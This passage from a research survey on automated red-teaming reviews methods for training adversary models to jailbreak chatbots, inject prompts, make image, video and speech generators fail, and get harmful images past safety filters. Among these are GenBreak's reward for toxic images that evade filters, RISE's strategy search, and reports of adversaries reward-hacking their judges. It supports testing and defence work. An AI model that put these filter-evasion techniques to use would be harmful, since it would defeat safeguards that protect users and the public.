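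The novelty bonus did worse here than in the original paper. Its success rate varied greatly between runs, and the researchers found the prompts it produced "fairly uniform to the human eye".

The table overstates how well the goal-based methods worked, because it counts any reply that a general moderation classifier flagged. By the criteria written for each goal, the adversary trained with one attempt succeeded only 15% of the time, and those trained with several attempts only 3%. The adversaries had learned to draw out content that the classifier would flag, whatever their instructions asked for, so a varied list of goals did not guarantee coverage. The problem did not arise in the study's other task, prompt injection, where the goal's own criterion was the only measure of success. There the adversaries succeeded in 32% to 42% of attempts, compared with 2% without training.

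Developers often already have large lists of known requests and tactics, and the difficulty is choosing which to combine. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts with 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics that other researchers had collected from the internet, which make about 672 million possible pairs of one request and one tactic. An earlier method, WildTeaming, chose combinations at random and had a language model turn each one into an attack.

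Zymet and colleagues replaced the random choice with a bandit, a program that repeatedly chooses among options and learns from each result. Their bandit is a neural network with only 2,201 weights in its simplest version. For each of 500 random combinations, it estimates the chance of success and how uncertain that estimate is. It then draws a random value for each combination from a bell curve centred on the estimate, with a width set by the uncertainty, and tries the combination with the highest value. Given only two combinations, one with a fairly certain estimate of 0.5 and one with a very uncertain estimate of 0.3, it might choose the second about a quarter of the time. It does not reuse a combination that has succeeded.

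They ran 10,000 trials against each of three target models, with a cautious setting that explores widely and an aggressive one that concentrates on what works. Against Llama-3-70B, the results were:

| Method | Successful attacks | Different requests among them | Average similarity of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | 876 | 864 | 0.146 |
| Cautious bandit | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.152 |
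| Aggressive bandit | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.240 |

The aggressive bandit had almost three times as many successes as the cautious one but found fewer different requests that the target would answer. It succeeded about four times with each request, while the cautious bandit rarely repeated one. The pattern was the same for the other two targets, so the cautious setting is better for a developer who wants to know which requests get through. But the method can only recombine what people have already documented. A single classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged all of these attacks, and Zymet and colleagues acknowledge that it may have misjudged both failed and successful ones.

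### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, learn to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. Suppose three prompts have rewards of 8, 6 and 2, which total 16. A GFlowNet should produce them 50%, 37.5% and 12.5% of the time, whereas a pure maximiser would produce only the first.

If R(x) is the reward and Z is the total over all prompts, training aims for p(x) = R(x)/Z. For an adversary that writes one token at a time, a common loss is

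$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \big(\log Z + \log p_\theta(x) - \log R(x)\big)^2$$

which is zero when the prompt has the right share. Suppose the adversary currently writes the three prompts 80%, 15% and 5% of the time. The first is above its 50% share and the other two are below theirs, so this loss pushes the first down and the others up. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the opposite. The average reward is 7.4, and only the first prompt beats it, so the first becomes even more common.

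If R(x) is p_ref(x) exp(s̄(x)/β), a GFlowNet has the same optimum, R(x)/Z, as the one derived earlier for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Its training differs because the loss above applies to any prompt, including one from an old batch, so the adversary can keep learning from a rare successful prompt that it no longer generates.

Sampling prompts in proportion to their reward doesn't ensure coverage of different causes of failure either. Suppose 900 prompts with a reward of 2 each all expose one cause, and a single prompt with a reward of 8 exposes another. The first cause accounts for 1,800 of the total reward of 1,808, so it gets 99.6% of the samples.

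*DiveR-CT* raises the related objection that matching rewards gives the adversary no incentive to look for new kinds of prompt. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) describe GFlowNets as notorious for unstable training and mode collapse, especially when the judge's scores are noisy. They also warn that the adversary can get stuck writing gibberish. One difficulty is that the program has to estimate Z, a total over every possible prompt. They avoid this by comparing prompts in pairs. In the example, a prompt with a reward of 8 should be four times as common as one with a reward of 2, and the program can check that ratio without knowing the total.

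Ozcam, Onen and colleagues tested the approach on recent small models in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026). They fine-tuned an adversary with 1.7 billion parameters on example attacks, trained it as a GFlowNet against Google's Gemma3-4b, and finally fine-tuned it on its own successful prompts. They sent each prompt to the target five times and counted it as a success if the average toxicity score was above 0.5. The success rate rose from 8% after the first stage to 79% after the last, while the average similarity between prompts fell from 0.62 to 0.54.

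That is encouraging, because ordinary reinforcement learning usually makes prompts more alike as it makes them more successful. But Ozcam and colleagues did not train a reward-maximising adversary for comparison, so the gain may not be specific to GFlowNets. They also describe the remaining similarity as high.

### How an adversary narrows during training

All these remedies are based on the assumption that an adversary left alone will end up producing a narrow range of prompts. Perez and colleagues' adversary had a fixed target and came to produce mostly questions about invisibility. A target that learns to refuse each successful attack might force the adversary to keep finding new ones. Tava's two studies measured how quickly the narrowing happens and whether a target model that keeps adapting prevents it.

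In the first study, an adversary with 14 billion parameters learned from success alone, apart from a very weak KL penalty. The target, Phi-4-mini, received new safety training after every two adversary updates. At each checkpoint, the adversary wrote eight attacks for each of 26 requests it had not trained on. Tava divided the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request by its value before training, so a score of 1 means no loss of variety.

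After 24 updates, the three runs had kept 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of their initial spread, while the share of requests for which the first attack succeeded had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. In two runs, the spread rose early on to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value, and it first dropped below 0.75 only after 10 to 12 updates. Measuring the spread after just five updates might therefore have suggested that training increased variety.

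Part of the fall came from longer prompts. Comparing only prompts of similar length gave 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Tava stopped the experiment after seeing low readings in all three runs, which makes the statistical intervals look more reliable than they are.

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) then compared an adapting target with a fixed one. A third version kept the adapting target but halved the adversary's learning rate. The last column gives the share of attacks that succeeded against the original, untrained target.

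| Version | Spread kept after 12 updates | Spread kept after 24 updates | Successful attacks after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting target | 0.891 | 0.552 | 84% |
| Fixed target | 0.496 | 0.519 | 67% |
| Adapting target, half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 53% |

The adapting target delayed the narrowing by about six updates but didn't prevent it. The final difference between the first two versions could be chance, because each version had only one run and these two already differed by 0.16 after two updates, when their settings were still identical. The difference after 12 updates is probably real, though. By then, the four runs with an adapting target and the normal learning rate, including the three from the first study, had kept between 0.70 and 0.89 of their spread, far more than the fixed-target run. Each round of target training was only about 12 optimisation steps, so a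 target that adapts more strongly might do better.

The second study also suggests why the attacks narrowed. New attacks resembling earlier successes succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those resembling earlier failures, even just after the target had been updated. A learner that follows success will therefore keep moving toward what worked before. In the first two versions, more than 80% of the adversary's training attacks began with the same four words by the last four updates.

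Counting shared word sequences would have revealed almost none of this convergence in meaning. The measure based on three-word sequences stayed within 4% of its starting value in every version, while the average embedding distance fell by almost half in the first two. The prompts still scored as varied in wording because most of the words after the opening differed.

### Likely prompts and determined users

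Most of these methods treat realism as a side condition, usually with a KL penalty. ASTPrompter, another adversary for language models, makes realism part of the goal. It searches for prompts that draw toxic replies and are probable under a language model, because probable prompts can come up in ordinary use.

The case for favoring realistic prompts is strong if users' prompts are mostly innocent. On a service that receives 100 million prompts a day, a plain question that makes up one in 1,000 prompts and fails 5% of the time would cause 5,000 failures a day. A bizarre prompt that makes up one in 10 million and fails 90% of the time would cause nine.

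However, a user who wants the failure will search for the bizarre prompt rather than draw prompts at random from everybody's traffic, and can then publish it. If 100,000 people copy it, it causes 90,000 failures. The prompt's low probability before the search is therefore a poor guide to how often the target will receive it afterwards.

For such users, a better test is how easily a person could discover the prompt. The OpenAI researchers penalize length partly for this reason, arguing that real people are more likely to come across short, simple attacks. A language model's probability is a poor measure of either kind of realism, since it mainly reflects fluency. Users often send messages full of typing errors, which may have low probability under a language model, and few write the smooth legal prose that has high probability.

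The weight given to a prompt's likelihood should therefore depend on the output criterion. If a chatbot must never give out certain information, one prompt that extracts it can be enough to do harm, so the developer should not discard that prompt for being unlikely. But hardly anyone tries to make an image model misspell a sign, so fixing a misspelling that occurs only on prompts no customer would write can usually wait.

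## Failures of clarity and fidelity

Suppose a user asks an image model for a photo of a cat. A grey smear would be unclear. A sharp photo of an empty sofa would be clear but unfaithful, because it has no cat in it. A good picture of a cat can still be useless to a later system, for example if the user's photo-sorting software files it under "fox".

The judge can usually recognise a smear without the prompt, but it needs the prompt to detect that the cat is missing. To score the sorting software's answer, it also needs a correct description of the picture.

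### Searching prompts and starting noise

*Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) introduces SAGE, which searches for ways to make an image model leave out the requested object. Most of its targets were diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over many steps, guided by the prompt. Either the prompt or the noise can cause a failure, so SAGE searches both.

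Every prompt begins with "A photo of a" and the name of an object, and the generator fails if the object doesn't appear. SAGE extends the prompt by having a language model suggest next words. It then uses gradients to find a vector that lowers the classifiers' confidence that the object is present, while keeping the vector close to one of the suggestions. SAGE adds the suggested word nearest to this vector and repeats the process up to ten times. At each step, it also optimises an imaginary following word, because a word that does no harm itself can make the next one much more disruptive.

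SAGE can also search the noise, keeping the prompt fixed and looking for a small change that removes the object. The gradient would normally have to pass back through hundreds of steps, shrinking to almost nothing on the way. To give it a shorter path, SAGE also mixes the change into the half-finished image at a later step, with a weight of 10%. It removes this shortcut before generating the final image.

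At first, most of the highest-scoring images did contain the object, but the classifiers had failed to recognise it. Liu and colleagues therefore added up the predictions of several classifiers, including one they had trained only on outlines, so it had to rely on shape rather than texture. In 40 repeated searches, people confirmed 32.5% of the finds without the outline classifier and 77.5% with it.

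The table gives the share of searches that succeeded against Stable Diffusion 2.1. The simple searches were a standard gradient attack for the noise, random sampling for the invented token (a vector that corresponds to no real word) and a greedy word search for the readable prompts.

| What the search changed | Simple search, by classifiers | Simple search, by people | SAGE, by classifiers | SAGE, by people |
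|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | 64.3% | 12.5% | 100% | 80.7% |
| Invented token | 0% | 0% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Readable prompt | 9.6% | 6.4% | 55.3% | 59.8% |

A readable prompt counted as a success if more than 10 of 100 images generated from it failed. That is a low threshold, but human evaluators found that an average of 67.5% of the images from successful prompts failed.

The first of four types of failure that Liu and colleagues describe comes from readable prompts. Stable Diffusion 2.1 typically drew "a photo of a cat and fish" well, but when "fighting" replaced "and", 97% of the images had no cat. When a prompt joined a cat and a dog with "chasing", 66% had no cat. Other prompts failed on numbers, fractions, viewpoints and parts of objects. DeepFloyd, an image model that processes prompts with a large language model, was better at relations between words but still had trouble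 with actions. About a third of its images for such prompts contained every requested object, but the objects looked strange or distorted. Better processing of the prompt seems to have replaced some failures of fidelity, such as missing objects, with failures of clarity.

In the second type, certain starting noise produces distorted images whatever the prompt. In the third, it produces a natural-looking picture of a suitable background without the object. Liu and colleagues argue that most of this noise is ordinary, because its values pass tests for the normal distribution the model draws from. Those tests ignore how the values are arranged, so noise with a very unusual pattern could also pass. Better evidence is that random sampling also produced both types. For five objects that SAGE had identified as fragile, the simplest prompt gave unrelated images 2.7% of the time in Stable Diffusion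 2.1, 9.2% in version 1.5 and 50.5% in GLIDE, an older model. SAGE's 70.7% success rate with readable prompts against GLIDE is therefore less impressive than it looks, because at GLIDE's rate almost any prompt about those objects would pass the 10% threshold.

The fourth type comes from the invented tokens. Adding one to "a photo of a cat" could make the model draw only a car, even though CLIP still rated the altered prompt as closer to the cat prompt than to a car prompt. These tokens are vectors that nobody can type, so users won't encounter this failure, but it does reveal a weakness in how the model represents language.

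### Objects that vanish or blend

*Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents ATM, a method that starts from a prompt naming an object and makes small changes to the wording. It can replace words or add new ones, but a mask keeps the object's name unchanged. ATM selects words with the Gumbel-softmax, and its loss favours fluent prompts that stay close to the original in meaning. A CLIP classifier assigns each generated image to one of 1,000 classes, and the attack succeeds if that class is not the requested one.

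Against Stable Diffusion, ATM succeeded for 91.1% of short prompts, such as "a photo of a bat", and 81.2% of long descriptions. Random changes succeeded for 79.2% of the short prompts and 41.4% of the long ones, so ATM's search made a large difference only for long prompts. Some of that difference arises because the random changes altered the long prompts less, leaving a similarity to the originals of 0.94, compared with 0.84 for ATM. Removing the terms that keep prompts fluent and similar to the originals raised ATM's success on long prompts to 91.3% but lowered similarity to 0.37.

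These rates probably overstate how often the model failed to follow the prompt it received. "A photo of a zebra and a giraffe" describes two animals, but the classifier assigns only one label, so a correct picture could count as a failure. When ATM changed "peak" to "peafowl" in a description of a mountain, a picture of a bird would have matched the new prompt. Most people who type "a bat and a ball" want a baseball bat. Du and colleagues also give no success figure for the unaltered prompts, so some of the reported successes may be images that the classifier would have misread anyway.

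Du and colleagues' explanations are more useful than the rates. The first is that objects take shape at different speeds. They compared the image at each of 50 steps with the final one and found that some objects were recognisable much earlier than others. They propose that the faster object takes over the outline, which would explain why the peafowl displaced the mountain. The mountain still vanished when they encoded the two phrases separately and joined the results, so the failure was not simply due to the text encoder mixing up the words. However, the evidence shows only a correlation between how fast objects form and which ones disappear.

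Du and colleagues have stronger evidence for their second explanation, that objects with similar rough shapes blend. The prompt "A silver salmon and a feather" produced a feather with the outline of a salmon. They ran the first eight steps of generation with a prompt for the salmon alone, then switched to a prompt for the feather, and got a very similar picture. When they switched to "a magician", no magician appeared.

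Ambiguous words explain other cases, such as the bat. Adding "traitor" to "warthog" turned the animal into something like a military vehicle. The last explanation is word order. In a description of clogs, replacing a word before "clogs" with "pistol" removed the clogs from the picture, but replacing a later word with it did not. Some of ATM's prompts also worked on Midjourney and DALL·E 2, but Du and colleagues tried only a small selection.

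### Incoherent, irrelevant and wrong text

In their black-box search for text failures, Maus and colleagues put six tokens in front of an ordinary request, such as "Explain list comprehension in Python", and sent the result to Vicuna, a chatbot with 13 billion parameters. The search adjusts vectors but converts each one to the nearest real token before testing, so it only scores prompts that somebody could type. They tried two search procedures. One makes random changes to part of the best candidate so far and keeps any improvement. The other, Bayesian optimisation, fits a statistical model to past scores and uses it to choose the next candidate.

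The score was the perplexity of the reply under GPT-2. For a reply of n tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})\right)$$

where p(w_t | w_{<t}) is the probability that GPT-2 gives each token after the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 10%, the perplexity is 10, and if every token has a probability of 1%, it is 100. To limit the effect of chance, Maus and colleagues generated five replies to each prompt and averaged the middle three.

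The searches often raised perplexity about tenfold, but perplexity is a poor measure of coherence. For one of the prompts about Python, all three replies that Maus and colleagues print are greetings in German, such as a welcome to a video channel. The sentences are fluent, but GPT-2 assigns them a low probability because it was trained mainly on English. The replies are clear but unfaithful to the request, and perplexity can't measure fidelity because it is calculated without the request. A correct answer with unusual words would also have high perplexity.

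*SECA* (2025) looks for failures closer to ordinary use than those caused by putting six unrelated tokens before a question. It rewords the question so that the target gives a wrong answer. A language model proposes rewordings, and the search keeps only those that meet five conditions for having the same meaning. Among these, it looks for the one that makes a chosen wrong answer most probable. If the target answers the original correctly and the rewording wrongly, the developer knows that the wording caused the error. SECA assumes that everything its proposer writes is coherent, though, so a person should still read the rewordings it finds. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses the same approach to find replies that contradict the source material the model was given.

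### Prompts scored by a later model

Yeo, Atanov and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models*, searched for prompts whose images another model handles badly, so that they could train the other model on those images. Their later models included a classifier for photos from wildlife cameras and a network that estimates the distance to each point in a room. The search solves

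$$\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_{\ell}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\phi(\cdot \mid x,\ell)}\big[L(f(y),\ell)\big]$$

where x is the prompt, ℓ the correct label, y the image, f the later model and L its loss, which is high when its answer is far from the label. The image model receives the label as well as the prompt. For the wildlife photos, it keeps the pixels of a real animal and draws new surroundings. For the rooms, it receives a map of distances and has to draw a room that fits.

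The loss is also high if the image no longer matches its label. In the wildlife task, the search sometimes led the image model to draw an elephant next to the giraffe it was supposed to keep. Suppose the classifier assigns 94% probability to "elephant" and 1% to each of the six other classes. With "giraffe" as the label, the loss is −log(0.01), or about 4.6. A camouflaged giraffe for which the classifier assigns equal probability to all seven classes has a loss of only 1.9. The search would therefore favor the image with the elephant, although the classifier made no error on it.

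Yeo and colleagues dealt with this by changing the reward. For the wildlife photos, they replaced the label with an even split across the seven classes and rewarded predictions close to it, so the unsure prediction gets the best possible score and the confident "elephant" gets a much worse one. For the rooms, where the search could make the image ignore the distance map, they stopped the search once the loss reached a set level. They also tried starting from a noisy copy of the original photo instead of pure noise, which kept the result closer to the photo. Another term pulled the images toward a description or a few examples of the conditions in which the later model would be used. This makes unrealistic images less likely and the images it finds more relevant.

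Tests on other images suggest that most labels stayed correct, since training on false labels should have made the later models worse. The distance network's average error on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged images was 4.93 with no extra training data and 5.03 with added images from the plain prompt "room". It fell to 4.36 with images from adversarial prompts, and to 4.20 when the search for those prompts started from noisy photos. With these two adversarial sets, the error on undamaged images rose slightly, from 2.35 to 2.49 and 2.59 respectively.

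The prompts that the search found depended partly on which model guided it. The next table shows the accuracy of two wildlife classifiers after training on images generated from different prompts.

| Source of the extra images | ResNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 72.9% | 73.1% |
| Search guided by ResNet | 84.0% | 72.6% |
| Search guided by ViT | 83.9% | 77.2% |

Yeo and colleagues conclude that images found with one model can significantly improve another, but only ResNet improved this way. ViT gained nothing from images found with ResNet.

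Even when a later model does give the wrong answer, the generator may be the cause. *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* (2024) describes a group of apparent classifier failures in which most of the images looked like cartoons. Adding "a realistic image" to the prompt removed the effect. The same doubt applies to *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (2026), which uses synthetic speech to test speech recognisers. If the synthetic voice skips a word, an accurate transcript will look like an error.

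### What still fails

Automated searches for unfaithful images have become much larger since SAGE. *FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 758 objects with up to two of 437 attributes, generated 25 images for each combination it tested, and used a vision-language model to check them. If "dog" fails, the search skips "jumping dog", which keeps the failing descriptions as short as possible. A small network trained on the results so far predicts which combinations will fail, which made the search about twice as fast. The search found 247,430 failing combinations in Stable Diffusion 1.5. This count is a poor measure of coverage, because any combination that succeeded less than 80% of the time counted as a failure, and 84% of the tested pairs of one object and one attribute fell below that line. Many of the failures presumably share a cause.

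More recent searches often use a language model to choose prompts. In *APT* (2026), an agent reads prompts and their scores, infers what the image model draws badly and writes new training prompts aimed mostly at those weaknesses. Judging has also become more detailed. SAGE's classifiers checked for a single object, while *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) scores an image against a prompt-specific checklist that accounts for how the items depend on each other.

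Newer image models still make mistakes with details and relations. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes and Goldblum, 2025) tested five models, including Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, for 27 specific faults and found systematic errors in objects and their attributes, such as the wrong number of objects in a given colour. *MetaLogic* (2025) compared images that Flux and DALL·E 3 generated from pairs of logically equivalent prompts. When the prompts differed only in the order of the items, the images failed to match in 54% of cases, so word order remained a problem two years after ATM. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), people who judged images less faithful after a model's reinforcement learning cited the action or pose in 41% to 44% of cases and the wrong kind of object in only 11% to 14%. SAGE's "fighting" prompts also concerned actions, but the usual fault was a missing animal.

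Video models can fail by generating a simpler scene than the prompt describes. *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures* (2026) gives the example of a prompt in which a wave flattens a sandcastle late in the clip. The model generates a sandcastle on a beach but no wave. Models also fail this way on unusual combinations, such as a snowy beach, and on negation, such as a highway with no vehicles. A judge that checks only clarity would pass all of these videos.

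*PhyRubric* (2026) tested Wan2.2, an open video model, and its judge gave 193 of 245 videos a score of 3 or lower for following the request or for obeying everyday physics. A language model then rewrote the prompts for 100 of the 193 to spell out what the first video had got wrong. The new videos followed the request better but did not obey physics better. Developers could therefore fix some failures of fidelity by rewriting users' prompts automatically, but physical errors probably require changes to the model.

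Speech models still skip, repeat and invent words. *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) also describes speech that collapses partway through into unrecognisable sound. Text that repeats a word is particularly difficult for these models. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026) tested six versions of three speech models on sentences in which a word such as "very" occurs several times in a row, and on matched sentences without the repetition. The models had trouble counting the repeats. Improbable wording can't explain this, because two language models assigned the matched sentences a lower probability in most pairs.

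An adversary for speech would need a judge that takes little compute, and *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) offers one for Qwen3-TTS and other systems. It flags a clip that takes more than one second per word or runs more than 50% longer than a real recording. Two of the researchers checked 100 clips of each kind and found invented, repeated or skipped words in 54 of the flagged clips and 3 of the unflagged ones. They report that the rule catches 94.7% of such failures, but that holds only if it flags half of all clips. If it flags 10%, it catches about two thirds, because 3% of the other 90% also fail. The rule also measures only time, so an adversary rewarded for triggering it could succeed with texts that the model reads correctly but slowly.

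## Inappropriate images

Many image services try to block sexual, violent or hateful pictures partly by checking the prompt before generating an image. The check is quick and stops many direct requests. But whether an output is inappropriate depends on the picture, and the prompt's wording doesn't reliably predict what the picture will show.

In 2026, researchers at Mindgard, a British AI security company, found that a slightly altered version of a widely shared prompt for making funny pictures led ChatGPT to produce gory and sexualised images, although the prompt didn't specify a subject. MyJoyOnline's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* relays what the company told the BBC. OpenAI added safeguards against this type of prompt, but further small changes still got past them, according to Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked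 into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026).

A hostile prompt can still produce an acceptable image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a test with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. OpenAI's system checks the request before generation and the finished image afterwards. One of the two models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, responded to 77.0% of the prompts with a safe image. The safeguards blocked another 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a forbidden image that the user would have seen. A judge that read only the prompts would have counted all of them as failures.

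Classifiers that check images also make mistakes. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (2026) found that classifiers such as GPT-4o and Gemini misjudged between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual images in its dataset.

Even a perfect image judge can rule only on the image it receives, and the same prompt can give an unacceptable picture on the next attempt. Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues (2026), in *DiSCO*, therefore define failure as a probability. If a system S, including all its filters, turns a prompt p into an image x, the prompt fails when

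$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim S(p)}\big[x \text{ is unsafe}\big] \;\ge\; 0.5$$

so at least half of its images must be unsafe. Their tests score only one image per prompt, though, which measures something else. Suppose 100 prompts each produce an unsafe image 30% of the time. None of them meets the definition, but one image from each would give an attack success rate of about 30%. If each prompt failed 60% of the time, all 100 would meet the definition and the test would report about 60%. Scoring one image per prompt estimates the average failure rate, but it can't identify the prompts that fail at least half the time.

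### Learning from a list of examples

AutoPrompt trains its adversary on the results of its own search. FLIRT, which Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not change the adversary's weights. Instead, it uses in-context learning, in which a language model reads a short list of example prompts and writes a similar one. The target model generates an image from the new prompt, and a judge scores the image. If the score is high enough, FLIRT adds the prompt to the list.

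Suppose the list holds three prompts whose images scored 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. A new prompt whose image scores 0.7 replaces the weakest one. The list's average rises from 0.43 to 0.60, and the adversary imitates a stronger set in its next attempt. FLIRT can use each success as an example for the next attempt, whereas Perez and colleagues' few-shot method showed the adversary successful questions from a pool collected beforehand.

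This approach needs no training, so a tester can use it with an adversary available only through a commercial interface. However, everything the search has learned is in the list, so once near-copies of one successful prompt fill it, the adversary has little else to imitate. Chance can also mislead the search. If a prompt produces an unsafe image one time in ten and the judge happens to see that image, the prompt stays on the list as though it always produced one.

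### Rewarding harmful images that pass the filter

In *GenBreak*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) write that earlier adversaries tended to find either prompts that produced harmful images but were easy to filter, or prompts that got past the filter but didn't reliably produce harmful images. GenBreak trains an adversary to find prompts that both get past the filter and produce harmful images. The version for the 2026 computer-vision conference CVPR, *GenBreak* (2026), suggests that developers use these prompts before release, for example to retrain their prompt filters.

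The adversary is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which is first trained to imitate examples from two datasets. To build one of them, Wang and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write 2,000 prompts each for nudity, violence and hate. They set aside 500 from each category as starting prompts and paired each of these with ten others at random, which gave 15,000 examples of turning one prompt into another.

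The other dataset contains prompts that had worked. A larger language model without safety training made 20 attempts from each starting prompt to get harmful images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. Its input each time included its earlier attempts and their scores. An attempt scored zero if a filter caught the prompt or the image. Wang and colleagues kept the best-scoring fifth, about 2,000 prompts for each kind of content.

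The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, again from the starting prompts. In simplified notation, the reward is

$$R = \lambda_1 T + \lambda_2\, b\,T + \lambda_3\, c\,T + \lambda_4 D_{\text{words}} + \lambda_5 D_{\text{meaning}} + \lambda_6 D_{\text{image}}$$

Here T is the image's toxicity score, b is 1 if neither the prompt nor the image triggers a filter and 0 otherwise, and c is 1 if the prompt contains no word from a list of sensitive terms and 0 otherwise. The D terms reward variety, and the λs are weights.

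With the weights of the first three terms set to 1, a prompt that contains a listed word and leads to a blocked image with a toxicity score of 0.8 earns 0.8. A prompt that avoids the listed words and gets an equally toxic image through the filter earns 2.4. A prompt that passes every check but produces a harmless image earns nothing. A flat bonus of 1 for passing the filter would have given this last prompt more than the blocked one.

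T counts even when the filter blocks the image, so the adversary can learn from near misses even while no images get through. This requires access to the blocked images, which Wang and colleagues had because they ran the image models and filters themselves, a setup they call gray-box.

GenBreak's variety terms follow Hong and colleagues' novelty bonuses, with two changes. GenBreak compares each prompt only with recent ones, so the adversary can return to an effective attack it used long ago. It also rewards images that look different from recent images, because two prompts with no words in common can produce nearly the same picture, and a filter retrained on both would gain little from the second.

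The toxicity score averages the ratings of up to three judges: MHSC, LLaVAGuard and NudeNet. Wang and colleagues use several judges partly to prevent reward hacking. For violence, they leave out NudeNet, which detects nudity. But the final count uses the same toxicity score as the reward, so it would include any false alarms the adversary had learned to cause.

The six adversaries each trained against Stable Diffusion 2.1 or Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, one for each combination of image model and kind of content. Both models had the same filter, made up of two text classifiers and an image checker.

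Wang and colleagues then tried the prompts on three commercial services whose filters they knew nothing about: Stability AI's Stable Image Core and versions of FLUX.1 on leonardo.ai and fal.ai. For nudity, the share of prompts that got past the safeguards and produced a sufficiently toxic image was 30% on the most resistant service, 70% on the least and 47% on the other. They made only one image from each prompt, so repeated tries didn't inflate these rates. This is good evidence of transfer because the adversary had never received a score from any of the three services.

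*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) used GenBreak and one other attack to test two newer image models, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Nano Banana Pro's worst-case safe rate was 54.00% and Seedream's was 19.67%, according to the project's website, *A Safety Report*. Seedream refused more often, so a developer who only counted refusals would have thought it was safer, but it produced highly toxic images when its filters failed.

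### Searching for strategies

*RISE* (2026), a preprint from the AI security company White Circle, gives reason to doubt many published success rates. The researchers reran three earlier attacks, which succeeded with 92% to 100% of prompts on the older models they were designed for. On OpenAI's DALL·E 3, all three scored zero, according to both their own judges and people. Success rates of 30% to 50% are common for well-defended systems, and *RISE* attributes them mostly to judge errors, reward hacking and successes that depend on particular starting prompts. Its reproductions are best efforts, because several methods rely on private data or carefully chosen starting prompts.

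White Circle's method searches for strategies, which are written instructions that a language model follows when it writes prompts. The language model applies a strategy to several short scene descriptions. The target model generates three images from each resulting prompt, and a Gemini model scores the images from 0 to 1 and gives its reasons. Another model reads the scores and reasons, then proposes a revised strategy.

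Most prompts fail against a well-defended service, so the search has to recognise strategies that work only occasionally. It gives each prompt the score of its best image and rates a strategy by the average of its three best prompts. Suppose 17 of one strategy's 20 prompts score 0 and the other three score 0.9, while another strategy's 20 prompts all produce slightly suggestive images that score 0.2. Averaging all 20 prompts would rank the second strategy higher, at 0.2 against 0.135, but averaging the best three ranks the first higher, at 0.9 against 0.2.

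In tests on an image model that the researchers ran themselves, rating each strategy by its five best prompts gave a success rate of 2.87%, compared with 2.4% for its three best and 0.92% for the average of all its prompts. However, using the best scores means that one false alarm from the judge can make a useless strategy look promising.

The search develops 16 groups of strategies separately and occasionally moves a strategy from one group to another. Without these transfers, the success rate fell from 2.87% to 0.56%. The success rate also fell several-fold when the search revised individual prompts instead of strategies. A strategy gets many chances to produce a rare success, and the tester can reuse it on new scenes.

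After 2,500 images, the search stops revising its strategies and keeps the five best. A bandit algorithm then divides another 1,500 images among them, giving more to those that keep scoring well. A public version of Qwen3-32B with its refusals removed wrote the prompts, and the main experiments didn't train any model.

A prompt counts as a success if at least one of its three images scores 0.7 or more. For nudity, people then checked the successes, and the main results count only those they confirmed. For most of the other categories, the researchers multiplied the judge's success rate by the judge's precision on a sample labelled by people. The table gives the judge's rate followed by the corrected rate.

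| Service | Nudity | Self-harm | Graphic violence | Hate | Suicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.4% / 13.3% | 1.8% / 0.9% | 10.1% / 5.4% | 69.9% / 32.9% | 21.4% / 10.1% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.8% / 9.5% | 50.5% / 47.0% | 54.9% / 20.9% | 33.6% / 21.3% | 15.0% / 9.0% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.1% / 3.3% | 14.3% / 11.2% | 38.1% / 19.1% | 51.7% / 31.0% | 12.3% / 7.4% |

People confirmed between 55% and 65% of the images that the judge counted as successful nudity attacks, even though the researchers had calibrated the judge against human labels. For violence on Nano Banana 2, they confirmed only 38%. People agree less with each other about categories such as violence than about nudity, because they may differ on whether a red liquid looks like blood. Small differences between cells in the table mean little, because the searches varied in length and two of the DALL·E 3 results used a different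 prompt writer.

No service was safest in every category. DALL·E 3 had the highest rate for nudity but by far the lowest for self-harm, so a developer who tested only for nudity would have learned little about the other categories.

### Did newer models get worse?

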